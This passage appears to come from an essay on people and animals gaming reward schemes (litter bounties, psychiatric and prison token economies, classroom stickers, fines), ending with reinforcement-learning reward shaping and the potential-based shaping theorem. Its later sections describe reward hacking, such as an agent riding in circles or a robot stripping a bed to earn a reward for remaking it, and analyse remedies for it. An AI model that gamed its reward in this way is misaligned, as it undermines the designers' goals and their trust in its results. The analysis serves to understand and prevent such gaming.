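- Powers, Osborne and Anderson, in a 1973 study that Burr reviews, offered 25 cents or a chance to win $20 to people who picked up litter in an unsupervised recreation area. The area became cleaner, though few people took part.
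- Casey and Lloyd (1977), in *Cost and Effectiveness of Litter Removal Procedures in an Amusement Park*, gave visiting children free rides for bags of litter. They calculated that this was about two and a half times as effective as paying cleaning staff, at about the same cost.

The improvement in the zoo's appearance is important because more deposits alone could just mean that visitors were putting in things they would never have dropped. The amusement park was protected in a different way, because its visitors changed constantly and a child had perhaps an afternoon to discover a trick and profit from it. In a hospital ward or a housing project, the same people take part every day and have much longer to learn.

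Burr's experiment shows that a reward for cleaning need not depend on how much litter is collected. At a provincial park in British Columbia in the summer of 1979, Burr asked 53 groups of campers to help collect litter, and all of them agreed. Burr gave them bags, and a set of prints or a recipe book for taking part. Collecting more litter earned no further reward, so the campers had nothing to gain by making extra litter. Litter at their campsites fell more, and more of the litter planted along the roads disappeared, than in a week when campers received bags and leaflets or in the three weeks when they received nothing.

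### How likely anyone was to notice

As Burr describes them, none of these studies reports people littering in order to be paid for cleaning up. But most recorded the amount of litter and did not track who dropped it. Burr criticises several for this, including the campground and amusement park experiments.

Littering is also hard to spot. In another experiment, Heberlein handed out more than 7,000 election leaflets on a street in a Wisconsin resort and later counted 138 on the ground. Observers watching for litterers saw only 58 people drop a leaflet, which is about 42% of the litter if each person dropped only one. That is half the detection rate needed to make sabotage unprofitable in the bed example with a fine of one token. A child who wanted to drop litter and collect it later would presumably take more care not to be seen than a tourist with an unwanted leaflet.

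The litter studies therefore document padding in the housing project, but no cases of people manufacturing litter. Because the studies observed individuals so little, the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody did it.

### The dolphin who tore up the paper

The best-known story about gaming a litter reward is about Kelly, a dolphin at the Institute for Marine Mammal Studies in Mississippi. According to Soundings' *Why dolphins are deep thinkers*, trainers taught the dolphins to hold on to any litter that fell into their pools and trade it for fish. When people dropped paper into the water, Kelly hid it under a rock at the bottom. Each time a trainer passed, she tore off a piece and traded it for a fish, then went back for another.

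Sunny Skyz's *A Dolphin Named Kelly Was So Smart, She Trained Her Humans* (2022) traces the story's fame to a 2003 Guardian article by Anuschka de Rohan. The story is an anecdote about one animal, and neither retelling reports how often Kelly tore paper or whether she did it less when trainers stopped giving her fish for it.

If the story is accurate, Kelly was padding, because she turned one delivery into several. She didn't put the paper in the pool, but she kept it there longer than necessary, so the trainers' rewards led to a dirtier pool than if she had handed over the whole sheet at once. The trainers could have removed the advantage of tearing by giving fish according to the size of the piece, or by rewarding all the dolphins when the pool was clear. If they had rewarded by size, Kelly could still have stored paper for later, but she would have gained less from it.

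### Paying only for secretly marked pieces

The marked item technique rewards people for collecting litter without rewarding them for litter they bring or drop themselves. Staff mark a few pieces of litter so that only staff can recognise them. People hand in whatever they find, and staff give a reward for any marked piece. Since collectors can't tell which pieces count, they have to pick up everything.

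Suppose 500 pieces of litter lie on the grounds, and staff have marked 10 of them and will pay $1 for each marked piece. Someone who collects all 500 earns $10, an average of 2 cents a piece. If the collector first drops another 500 pieces, collecting everything takes twice the work and would earn $20 at an ordinary rate of 2 cents a piece, but still earns only $10 under the marked item technique.

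The earlier argument assumed that the payer cannot tell a problem the party made from one it found, and marking removes that assumption. Staff still don't know who dropped an unmarked wrapper, but they don't need to because they never pay for one. Marking also stops people from filling bags at home, which was the problem in the housing project.

In 1975, Hayes, Johnson and Cone gave inmates at a federal youth prison money or special privileges for handing in marked pieces of litter from the grounds. They concluded that the method seemed effective for clearing litter already on the ground. Burr cautions that a prison is highly controlled, so the results may not carry over to other places.

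Bacon-Prue, Blount and colleagues (1980), in *An Evaluation of Three Litter Control Procedures*, ran a replication in a residential institution for people with intellectual disabilities. They divided the grounds into 57 areas and sorted these into five groups by amount of litter. They then counted litter in randomly chosen areas, daily for four of the groups and weekly for the fifth. After a baseline period they put bins in busy places, and then paid two residents to pick up rubbish. Next they placed marked pieces of litter on the grounds, paid $1 for each one returned, and put up a photograph of the finder. Finally they repeated the bin procedure and then the marked-litter procedure.

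The marked items reduced litter, while the bins and the two paid workers made no noticeable difference. The researchers brought the technique back after a break, which makes it less likely that the improvement was a coincidence. But 130 residents took part in the marked item scheme, and they could pick up far more than two workers could. The photographs may also have been as attractive as the dollar. The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much the secret marks contributed. To measure that, the researchers would have needed to offer the same 130 people an ordinary payment for each piece of litter.

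The technique depends on secrecy, because anyone who learns to recognise the marks can collect the ten valuable pieces and ignore the other 490. People could also forge marks or steal promising bags from one another. A marked sheet torn in half might earn two rewards, as Kelly's paper did, unless staff check for this. If managers put out more marked pieces where the grounds look dirty, or stop the scheme once the grounds look clean, collectors again have a reason to keep the grounds dirty.

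Searching through litter for the pieces that earn a reward could even spread it around. In a 1975 experiment, La Hart and Bailey planted litter and gave children plastic badges for finding marked pieces. The reward reduced the planted litter, but some of it turned up in a part of the site that had been clean. Burr suggests that children may have picked pieces up, looked for the mark and dropped the unmarked ones. If so, the reward made that area dirtier as a side effect of the search, since the children had nothing to gain from the litter they dropped.

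Checking the litter is also laborious. Hayes and colleagues suggested ways to screen it on a large scale, including magnetic tape, fluorescent paint under ultraviolet light, and radioactive isotopes with Geiger counters. Burr considered the technique impractical beyond a small site and pointed out that the isotopes would be a health hazard.

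## Gaming recorded in wards, prisons and classrooms

Token economies left a fuller record of cheating than the litter experiments did, because staff dealt with the same people every day for months. In *The Token Economy: An Evaluative Review* (Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis, 1972), Alan Kazdin and Richard Bootzin include a section on how people got round the rules. They mention stolen tokens, back-up rewards obtained through sex, and behaviour out of the staff's sight. They do not mention anyone causing a problem to earn tokens for fixing it.

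The methods on their list let patients get rewards without doing the work. Patients can steal tokens, exchange sex for cigarettes, or claim tokens for work they haven't done when staff can't see their behaviour. Exchanging sex for cigarettes may well involve coercion, which would make it far more serious than a lost token. Nothing on the list makes a ward dirtier or a patient's behaviour worse for the sake of a later reward.

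### Theft and trade

One remedy that Kazdin and Bootzin report is to mark each person's tokens so that nobody else can spend them. Milan and colleagues used personal chequebooks at Draper for the same purpose, which made it harder for men to "bootleg" the back-up rewards, meaning to get them without doing the work first. On Birath and Hendrick's psychiatric unit in Los Angeles, each patient has a named card to prevent a "black market" among the patients, and nurses carry ink stamps to add a star for each target behaviour.

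Marking tokens doesn't stop people from passing on the goods they buy with them. A patient in Los Angeles can still give away hand cream from the unit's shop, and a man at Draper could have used a packet of cigarettes to settle a debt. Draper also had a second shop, where the prison sold similar goods for ordinary money. Some men received plenty of money from their families, while others had only the 50 cents a fortnight that the prison gave them. Milan and colleagues, describing the prison in general rather than its token economy, wrote that men with no money had to turn to rackets and prostitution. This suggests that some of the trading on Kazdin and Bootzin's list would have gone on without tokens.

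Staff may know little about such trade. *Gambling and hidden practices in forensic psychiatry* (Hansen, Sørensen and colleagues, 2026) describes informal loans and debts that patients kept hidden. It draws on interviews with eight patients and seven staff on Danish wards, which were about gambling rather than tokens.

Theft and trade weaken a token economy because a patient who can get coffee another way has less reason to make the bed, but they don't give anyone a reason to unmake it.

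### Slipping past the time clock

The best-measured form of gaming at Draper was leaving the cellblock without punching the time clock, which men did to avoid paying for their time away. Staff made rounds every 30 to 45 minutes on average, and the fine for a man they found missing was always more than he would have paid by clocking out.

The men broke the rule anyway. When staff pressed them on why, they said staff missed most violations, so in the long run violators came out ahead of the men who followed the rule.

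Their reasoning is sound. Suppose a man wants to leave for 15 minutes, at a charge of one point a minute, and being caught sneaking out adds another 20 minutes to the charge. He loses 15 points if he clocks out. If he sneaks out, he loses 35 points when staff notice and none when they don't, so he loses fewer points on average by sneaking out as long as staff notice less than 43% of the time. The 15 and 20 minutes are invented, but the detection rate could easily fall below that threshold in a scheme where staff miss most violations.

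Milan and colleagues considered checking more often, but staff had other duties. They also considered bigger fines, but preferred to reward people for following the rule. A man who went a whole day without a detected violation earned half an hour of free time off the cellblock, which he could use the following Sunday. Before introducing this reward, the researchers had made the checks harder to predict by having staff shuffle seven cards marked from 0 to 60 minutes, draw one and set a timer for the next round.

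| Period | Detected violations per man per hour |
|---|---|
| 14 days of unpredictable checks | 0.025 |
| The same period without its first day | 0.018 |
| 21 days with the free half-hour added | 0.007 |
| Two weeks after the free half-hour ended, with unpredictable checks | 0.006 |
| Three test days after staff had gone back to choosing their own times | 0.017 |

The free half-hour appears to have cut violations by more than half. However, the rate stayed low for two weeks after the reward ended and was higher again only after staff had stopped using the cards. The unpredictable checks may therefore have caused much of the drop. The figures imply a rate of about 0.12 on the first day of these checks, equivalent to 18 violations among 22 men on a seven-hour weekday, and the equivalent of about three a day over the next 13 days.

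The men were avoiding a charge, and their absences created nothing for them to repair. The reward for honesty gave them no reason to create a problem either, because any man could earn the free time by clocking out properly, even if he had never broken the rule.

### Checking the bed instead of watching the work

Staff who can't watch people work can look for physical traces of the work, such as a made bed. Kazdin and Bootzin report this as another remedy, and Draper used it for most of the morning tasks. Dressers and the floors below them had to feel free of dust, and the rater also judged a shave by touch. Getting up on time leaves no lasting trace, so the rater had to see that the man was not touching his own bed or anyone else's.

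The officer couldn't tell from a made bed who had made it. A man could have given a neighbour cigarettes to make his bed and still earned the 60 points, though Milan and colleagues don't report this happening.

Checking for traces of an act instead of watching it also changes what the hospital or prison is rewarding. If a hospital wants to reward the act of making a bed but has an attendant inspect the bed once at 8 a.m., it is using a state reward. This remedy for evasion therefore also removes the incentive for padding and manufactured problems. The incentive would return if the attendant went round all morning giving a token for each freshly made bed.

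Studying is harder to check. In one Draper experiment, students worked through chapters of a grammar course, and each student and tutor earned 120 points per chapter, regardless of how long it took or how well the student did on the tests. With an ordinary textbook, the researchers couldn't tell whether students answered each question before looking at the answer. They built a teaching machine that showed one question at a time and could not run backwards, so students could not change an answer after seeing the correct one. In a third arrangement, other prisoners tutored the students, and project staff frequently took the tutors' place to verify the recorded results.

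This arrangement invited students to rush, but their test scores give no evidence that they learned less when nobody could check their answers. The seven students who finished the course averaged 89% on tests a day later, whether they had used the textbook, the machine or a tutor. After a week, the averages were 86%, 88% and 85%, and the differences were not significant. With only seven students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest amount of skimming.

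The people doing the checking can also be a weak point, although the officer's ratings at Draper showed no systematic bias. Milan and colleagues observed that prisoners living under threats and punishment find ways to manage their guards, sometimes making elaborate efforts to change the guards' behaviour. Favouritism lets a prisoner earn points for poor work, but it doesn't reward him for creating the need for that work.

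### Hoarding and collapse

Hoarding also worried the staff at Draper, although the men had earned the points they saved. The average balance settled at about 2,400 points, close to a week's basic earnings. A quarter of the men had saved more than a month's earnings. These men were still working well, but Milan and colleagues feared they would soon have little reason to earn more.

The staff therefore announced that men could carry no more than 600 points over from Sunday to Monday each week. The limit did not apply to special savings accounts for ordering goods from the Sears and Penney's catalogues. Nobody had put points into these accounts before, but on the Sunday before the limit took effect, the men deposited an average of just over 1,400 each. After that, the average balance carried over fell to about 300, and the men spent somewhat more on time away from the cellblock at weekends,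 just before they would have lost their unused points.

This was sensible budgeting within the rules, so it doesn't count as gaming. But the men responded to a new rule within a week. Together with the time clock, that makes it hard to argue that they failed to manufacture problems because they couldn't work out what earned rewards.

Whole programmes often failed for reasons that had little to do with cheating. For *Token economy systems*, Hall and Baker (1973) sent a questionnaire to British programmes and noted their relatively high rate of breakdown. They discuss causes including poor selection of patients, inadequate training of ward staff, an undefined role for the supervising psychologist and poor cooperation from administrators.

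Montenegro (2024), in *Psychiatric Experiments with "Community" Under Dictatorship and Authoritarianism*, describes a programme that collapsed at El Peral, a psychiatric hospital on the outskirts of Santiago, Chile. It started in 1976 with 31 patients and grew to include all 150 on the ward. Some older workers resisted it because they thought the patients could never change. A former nurse recalled objecting when psychologists had patients washed in cold water as a punishment for wetting the bed. The nurse blamed this practice for pneumonia and deaths. The military government also pressured the programme, and the trained staff eventually resigned together. The patients kept accumulating points but could no longer exchange them for anything.

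In this case the hospital cheated the patients by failing to honour what they had earned. Montenegro's account relies on archives and on interviews with 44 people about events some forty years earlier. None was a patient from the programme that replaced the token economy, because most of those patients had died or were too frail to take part. Patients would have known about tricks that staff never noticed, so the lack of their testimony also leaves a gap in the history of gaming.

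### Misbehaving and then complying

When only compliance earns a reward, misbehaving and then complying is the closest human parallel to stripping a bed in order to remake it. Suppose a teacher gives a sticker whenever a pupil does as asked. A pupil who sits quietly may go a long time without being asked to do anything, while one who throws a pencil on the floor is told to pick it up and gets a sticker for doing so.

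The teacher means to reward obedience, but the pupil earns a sticker for restoring order and gets no penalty for disturbing it, so this is a one-sided transition reward. If the pupil throws more pencils as a result, the extra throwing is a manufactured problem.

A simple reinforcement learning model shows how a pupil can learn this chain without planning it. The pupil estimates how well each action turns out and, after acting, moves that estimate halfway towards the result. The result of picking up the pencil is the sticker, worth 1. The result of throwing it is the current estimate for picking it up, multiplied by a discount factor of 0.9. Both estimates start at zero, and the first pencil falls by accident.

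| Times through the sequence | Estimate for throwing | Estimate for picking up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The first sticker raises only the estimated value of picking up the pencil. The next time the pupil throws a pencil, the throw leads to something the pupil has learned to value, so the estimate for throwing rises too, and it eventually approaches 0.9. A behaviour analyst would say that the teacher's request has become a reward in its own right because it signals that a sticker is available.

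Real pupils also have reasons not to throw pencils. They might dislike being told off, or care what their friends think. The model only shows that the habit can develop without anyone thinking "if I throw this, I'll get a sticker".

### Chains that form by accident

The pencil thrower earns more stickers by throwing pencils. A similar chain might form even when the misbehaviour brings no extra reward, because a reward often comes soon after it.

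Catania and Cutts (1963), in *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, tested this with two buttons. Rewards for pressing the first button became available at varying intervals, averaging 30 seconds. Pressing the second button never earned anything, but participants often kept pressing it. Catania and Cutts attributed this to the rewards that frequently came when participants went back to the first button.

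The schedule makes this mistake easy to understand. If rewards become available at random and stay available until collected, a press one second after the last has about a 3% chance of earning one. After ten seconds on the other button, the first press back has about a 28% chance. Switching buttons may therefore seem to work, even though the time away doesn't create extra rewards.

Catania and Cutts then added a changeover delay, so that the first button could not produce a reward until some time after the last press on the second. This reduced or eliminated the useless presses.

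Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, doubt that accidental rewards explain the result. People may press a second button because it is similar to one that works, or in reaction to the change in the rules. The success of the delay doesn't show which explanation is right, because the delay also makes anyone who keeps switching to the useless button wait longer for each reward.

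Other research that Ingvarsson and Fernandez review suggests that accidental chains are fairly weak. In an experiment by Ono, 20 students could operate three levers while rewards arrived regardless of what they did, and only three students developed consistent superstitious habits. When experimenters taught pigeons to peck a key for food and then delivered the food regardless of pecking, the pecking often fell to almost nothing. Behaviour that used to earn a reward sometimes persists after the reward stops depending on it, but this seems to be rare and brief.

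These findings cast doubt on chains in which the misbehaviour does nothing to increase the reward. They give much less reason to doubt that a pupil would learn to throw pencils, because throwing them brings more stickers.

### How a delay helps in treatment

The same sequence can arise in functional communication training, which teaches people to ask for what they want instead of hitting, screaming or breaking things to get it.

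*Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* describes the procedure with four participants. Three used destructive behaviour to get toys or other items, and the fourth to get attention. In training, the therapist withheld what the participant wanted and prompted a request, at first immediately and later after delays of 2, 5 and 10 seconds. Touching or handing over a picture card earned 20 seconds of the item or attention, while destructive acts earned nothing. The researchers evaluated the treatment with a reversal design, stopping and restarting it as Ayllon and Azrin did with their tokens.

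The timing of the prompts didn't depend on destructive behaviour, so hitting someone would not have brought a prompt sooner. But under a rule that ignores hitting, a child can still hit, hand over the card and get the toy. With a changeover delay, the child has to wait after hitting before a request will work.

Suppose a hit takes 2 seconds, handing over the card takes 2 seconds, and the therapist adds a 5-second delay after any hit. These times are invented, but the 20 seconds with the toy match the training procedure.

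| What the child does whenever the toy goes away | Length of each round | Time with the toy in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for it | 22 seconds | 4 min 33 s |
| Hits, then asks, with no delay | 24 seconds | 4 min 10 s |
| Hits, then asks, with a 5-second delay | 29 seconds | 3 min 27 s |

Without the delay, hitting reduces the child's play by 23 seconds in five minutes, a loss that would be easy to overlook. The delay raises the loss to 66 seconds and prevents the toy from ever arriving straight after a hit. Aubrey Daniels' *Are We Superstitious About "Superstitious" Behavior?*, an article from a consultancy, notes that practitioners often use a procedure related to the changeover delay.

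A delay works well here because the child can get the toy just by asking. It is less reliable when misbehaviour creates the opportunity to earn the reward. If the teacher in the earlier example hands over the sticker two minutes late, a patient pupil still benefits from throwing the pencil. The teacher would do better to give no sticker for anything the pupil picks up within two minutes of throwing the pencil.

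Birath and Hendrick use a much longer version of this. A patient who threatens or attacks someone keeps the stars already earned but can't earn any more until the next day. The card has room for 12 stars a day, so a patient could miss all 12 after an outburst in the morning but might miss none after one in the evening.

*Chaining Differential Reinforcement of Compliance and Functional Communication Training* (Ferris, Howard and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing whether rewarding compliance encourages misbehaviour. It compared treatments for people whose challenging behaviour helped them escape from demands. Rewarding compliance produced a lot of compliance, but also elevated levels of challenging behaviour. Functional communication training reduced the challenging behaviour more but led to less compliance. Combining the two treatments in sequence produced high compliance and low challenging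 behaviour overall. All the participants preferred functional communication training to being rewarded for compliance.

The results for rewarding compliance could mean that people learned to misbehave and then comply, or that they simply disliked the tasks and kept trying to get out of them, while sometimes complying for the reward. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could check whether outbursts tended to come just before compliance, and whether they became less frequent when a reward could no longer follow soon after.

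### The bribery objection

Many parents and teachers have a broader worry, which is that rewards are bribes and children will misbehave to get them. O'Leary, Poulos and Devine discussed this kind of objection in a 1972 article, *Tangible Reinforcers: Bonuses or Bribes?*

The objection is strongest when the offer comes after the trouble has started. If a father promises sweets to a child who is screaming in a supermarket, the child learns that screaming helps, because walking round quietly would have earned nothing. If the father promises the sweets at the door for a quiet trip, the child might end up with the same sweets at the checkout, but screaming can only lose them.

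Classroom programmes can fall somewhere in between. A teacher may announce the rules in advance but offer tokens only to the most disruptive pupils. A well-behaved classmate might then decide to misbehave to get into the programme and earn tokens by improving. This would be a manufactured problem, although the pupil might need to create it only once.

In a 1975 experiment, *Does Use of Tangible Rewards with Individual Children Affect Peer Observers?*, Pauline Christy rewarded individual preschool children for sitting down while their classmates watched, and did not find that the classmates became more disruptive. This is some reassurance about jealousy and imitation, but weaker evidence about children misbehaving to qualify for rewards, because the classmates may have had no reason to think that misbehaving would get them one.

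The simplest way to remove the incentive is to let every pupil earn tokens on the same terms, as the men at Draper could earn their free half-hours. This costs more, and some tokens will go to children who would have behaved well anyway.

### Rare, unrecorded or prevented?

Manufactured problems may have been rare. Kazdin and Bootzin reported that people obtained rewards through sex, so embarrassment probably doesn't explain why their list leaves out sabotage. The men at Draper spoke openly about beating the time clock, so if they had also been scattering rubbish to earn points for sweeping it up, the staff might well have heard about it.

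However, a review can include only what the original programmes noticed and recorded. Victims of theft may complain, and staff can detect unpaid absences by comparing the time cards with who is present. It is harder to detect a patient stripping a bed and remaking it, because there is no victim and the bed passes inspection.

The most systematic observations at Draper would probably also have missed a man making a mess to clean up later. Milan and colleagues used a checklist of 58 activities, including looking after one's living area. On Thursdays and Saturdays, a researcher walked through the cellblock every 45 minutes and recorded what each man was doing. Thursdays had seven observations, between 4:30 and 9:45 p.m. If a man spent ten seconds making a mess during those hours, an observer had about a 1 in 270 chance of seeing him. The researchers also considered activities that made up 1%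 or less of observations too infrequent to analyse.

The payment rules at Draper provide a more specific explanation. Like bed-making, the other morning tasks were rewarded only once a morning, and the cleaning jobs paid a fixed daily total, so a man would have earned nothing more that day by making a second mess and cleaning it up. He also had no need to make one for the next day, because beds, beards and floors need attention every morning anyway.

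Limits like these plausibly prevented most manufactured problems in hospitals and prisons, though their designers may have had other reasons for using them. This explanation works less well for classrooms and therapy sessions in which an adult rewards compliance many times an hour. Misbehaving and then complying would earn the most rewards in these settings, and the results that Ferris and colleagues report leave the question open there.

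A programme could test the conjecture by alternating between rewarding a repair once a day and rewarding it every time, while an observer who had no part in giving out tokens counted how often things needed repair. None of the programmes described here made that comparison.

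## Fines for decline and the potential-based rule

Paying for a repair only once a day limits what anyone can gain by causing problems. A more direct remedy is to take back what an improvement earned when things get worse again, which turns a one-sided transition reward into a two-sided one. Token economies can do this through fines, or response cost, though fines on a real ward can fall well short of this ideal. Designers of reinforcement learning systems can use a formula published in 1999 by Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved that it doesn't change which policies are best.

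### Fines on a ward and in a classroom

Winkler (1970), in *Management of chronic psychiatric patients by a token reinforcement system*, tested fines separately from rewards on a ward for long-term patients. Winkler measured five types of behaviour that earned tokens, two that neither earned nor cost any, and two that staff fined. In the first of three experiments, staff briefly stopped the tokens. In the second, patients got tokens regardless of how they behaved. In the third, staff dropped the fines in one area and kept them in another.

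The third experiment is the useful one here because a bad week should worsen patients' behaviour in both areas, so a change in only one points to the fines. Winkler concluded from the three experiments that the token procedures had produced the improvements on the ward.

A token scheme is two-sided only if it fines people for undoing whatever earned a token, and the fine is as large as the token. A ward that rewards bed-making and fines shouting still has a one-sided reward for bed-making, even if the fines reduce shouting, because unmaking a bed carries no fine.

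*Reward, cost, and self-evaluation procedures for disruptive adolescents* (Kaufman and O'Leary, 1972) compared rewards with fines among 16 pupils in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers put the pupils into two reading classes, balanced for six pupil characteristics and for how much the teacher liked them. One class was rewarded and the other was fined. The researchers introduced tokens, withdrew them, brought them back and later swapped the classes' meeting times. In both classes, disruption fell markedly and reading improved. The classes did not differ significantly, and the researchers saw no adverse side effects in the class with fines.

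With so few pupils, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but there is also a reason to expect little difference. Suppose a lesson has ten periods and a pupil behaves well in eight. A teacher who gives a token for each good period hands over eight tokens. A teacher who gives out ten at the start and takes one back for each bad period also leaves the pupil with eight. If the amounts match, the two procedures reward the same thing and differ only in how they feel to the pupil. The experiment is therefore some evidence that a class can tolerate fines, but it doesn't test whether adding a fine to a one-sided reward stops pupils from making trouble in order to be rewarded for correcting it.

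In the last phase, pupils rated their own behaviour and received prizes based on those ratings. They could have misbehaved and still earned prizes by lying about it, but disruption stayed low.

### Residents who could not pay

Fines can also cut people off from the rewards that make a token economy work. Doty, McInnis and Paul (1974), in *Remediation of negative side effects of an on-going response-cost system*, describe residents they call "extremely regressed", many of whom had unpaid fines and so could not get the back-up rewards. Someone in that position has little reason to earn another token, because it buys nothing until the debt is cleared.

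Doty and colleagues kept the fines but let residents "purchase eligibility" to use the back-up rewards again by paying something towards their outstanding fines. The terms for clearing the debt depended on how long a resident had gone without a new fine. Residents then paid off more of their fines, incurred fewer new ones and used the rewards more. Doty and colleagues introduced both changes at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

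Heavy fines may also be an early sign that a patient will drop out. In *Analysis of outcome variables of a token economy system*, Comaty and colleagues (2001) followed 51 patients with intellectual disabilities, of whom 31 also had a severe behaviour disorder and 20 a serious psychiatric disorder. Within three weeks, the patients who didn't go on to complete the programme had received significantly more fines and earned significantly fewer tokens than the others. The fines may have discouraged them. But patients with the most difficult behaviour would tend to receive more fines and also be more likely to have their treatment terminated, as happened to 14 of the 31 with behaviour disorders. The study can't separate these explanations.

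### Fining an empty account

Staff can't take tokens from someone who has none. Suppose a patient makes the bed, earns a token, spends it on coffee straight away and then strips the bed. The fine for stripping the bed is one token, but the patient has none left, and remaking the bed earns another. The scheme is meant to fine decline as well as reward improvement, but the fines don't work on anyone who spends tokens quickly.

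Staff can record the fine as a debt and deduct it from the next token, much as Draper did with overdrafts. Remaking the bed then earns nothing overall, so there is no point in stripping it. But if debts grow beyond anything the patient expects to repay, neither another fine nor another token makes a difference, and the patient has no reason to make the bed. Cancelling the debts gives patients a reason to work again, but fines won't deter those who expect another cancellation. Doty and colleagues found a compromise in which residents still had to pay something and gained by staying out of trouble.

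The hospital could avoid this difficulty by giving every patient a deposit at the start and taking fines out of it, or by paying a small amount for each hour that the bed stays made and charging no fines.

This argument is based on the schemes' rules. There seems to be no study of whether patients with empty accounts caused more problems than patients with savings.

A reinforcement learning agent can't run out of tokens, because its reward is a number that can go as far below zero as the designers like. But if they replace negative rewards with zero, they make the reward one-sided in the same way.

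### The potential-based rule

The main reward in a reinforcement learning task often comes too rarely for an agent to learn from it quickly, so designers may add an extra reward for progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can backfire. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) says that Ng, Harada and Russell were responding to cases like the simulated cyclist that rode in circles to collect a progress reward.

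Potential-based shaping starts by giving each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ by action a is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the score of the state it enters, reduced by the discount factor, and loses the score of the state it leaves. The theorem has two parts:

- **Sufficiency:** take any task with a discount factor below 1 and any bounded score Φ. Adding F to the task's reward leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was.
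- **Necessity:** if an extra reward F(s, a, s′) doesn't have this form for any Φ, there is some combination of task reward and transition probabilities for which adding it changes the set of optimal policies.

The first part was not entirely new. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes updated in 2025, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975 and Ng, Harada and Russell with the partial converse.

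To see why the first part is true, follow an agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, and add up the extra rewards with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes away γΦ(s₁). The second also contributes γ²Φ(s₂), which the third takes away. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because everything in the middle cancels and leaves

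γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task goes on forever, γ^T shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so it shifts every policy's total by the same amount and leaves the gaps between policies unchanged. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also proves that the whole ranking of policies stays the same.

If the agent returns to s₀ after T steps, the sum is (γ^T − 1)Φ(s₀). This usually isn't zero, and some steps in the loop may earn a positive reward. Bahrpeyma warns against the common claim that loops earn no shaping reward. The proof shows that an agent can't gain an advantage by looping, because anything else it could do leads to the same total in the end.

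### A bed with three states

Suppose a stripped bed scores 0, a bed with its sheets on scores 1, and a fully made bed scores 2. Let γ be 0.9. Under the potential-based rule, putting the sheets on earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and finishing the bed earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. Stripping the made bed earns 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2. Leaving it made also earns a slightly negative reward, 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2.

A robot that strips the made bed, puts the sheets back on and finishes it again collects

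−2 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.8 = −0.542

A robot that leaves the bed alone for the same three steps collects

−0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.81 × 0.2 = −0.542

The totals are equal, so the robot gains nothing by sabotage.

The penalty for leaving a bed made cancels the extra reward for making it. A robot that starts with a stripped bed receives a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.62 for making it. If it then leaves the bed made for ever, it loses 0.2 at every step, and the discounted total of those losses is also exactly 1.62. The potential-based rule alone therefore gives the robot no reason to make the bed. That reason has to come from the main reward, and the extra reward only provides some of the encouragement earlier.

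This encouragement can still greatly affect how fast the robot learns. *Reward Shaping* describes the ideal case, in which each state's score equals the best total the agent could earn from there. The extra reward then accounts for all the future consequences of an action, so the agent can choose well by looking one step ahead. Nobody knows those totals before solving the task, so designers use a rough guess.

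Wiewiora proved in 2003 that a fixed potential has the same effect as starting each estimate at the state's score, for simple learners that keep a table of estimates, like the pupil with the pencil. Bahrpeyma explains that this holds only if the learner chooses by comparing actions with one another, regardless of how high the estimates are overall.

The theorem doesn't determine how fast an agent learns. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), speed can depend on how designers define the potential. Bahrpeyma describes an example from Müller and Kudenko, who found in 2025 that adding the same constant to every score made shaping more effective in deep reinforcement learning, where agents use neural networks. In theory, this should not change the best policy, because adding a constant c only subtracts (1 − γ)c from the reward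 at every step.

### In what sense the rule is necessary

The necessity part of the theorem means that no other kind of extra reward is safe in every possible environment, though other kinds may still cause no trouble in some environments.

If an extra reward is not potential-based, it gives different totals for at least two endless paths from the same state. Someone can then design a task in which the path with the smaller extra reward is slightly better by the main reward. Adding the extra reward makes the other path score higher, so the agent takes the wrong path.

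The original proof assumed that designers know nothing about the environment, so that any state might follow any other. Designers usually know more. For example, they might know that a robot on a grid can't jump across the room, even if they don't know where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues proved that the potential-based form is still the only safe one under such partial knowledge, as long as different actions could lead to the different states that might come next.

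Designers who know more than that have more freedom. If they know that the vacuum cleaner can't put dirt back, for example, they can reward it for each gram it collects, though this reward could still distract it from its other tasks.

Researchers have also found other safe forms by adding assumptions. Much of this work concerns curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and can lead it away from its task. Bahrpeyma reviews three recent approaches:

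- Forbes and colleagues (2024) let the agent collect bonuses but subtract every one in full by the end of the episode. The deduction doesn't have to come at the moment when things get worse.
- Forbes and colleagues (2025) use the agent's own estimates to correct each bonus, so that actions that are worse for the main task never look better. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, this kept the benefit of curiosity where earlier corrections lost it. The guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies.
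- Lidayan and colleagues (2025) apply the score to what the agent has learned. If the score can only rise and has a ceiling, the bonuses eventually run out, and the agent ends up as close to the best policy as one likes.

### Two-sided payment amounts to a state reward

The two-sided transition reward on the ward is slightly different from the potential-based rule. A hospital that pays a token for making a bed and takes one for unmaking it uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the discount factor. The two are related by a simple identity:

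Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

To check it, add γΦ(s′) and (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which makes Φ(s′).

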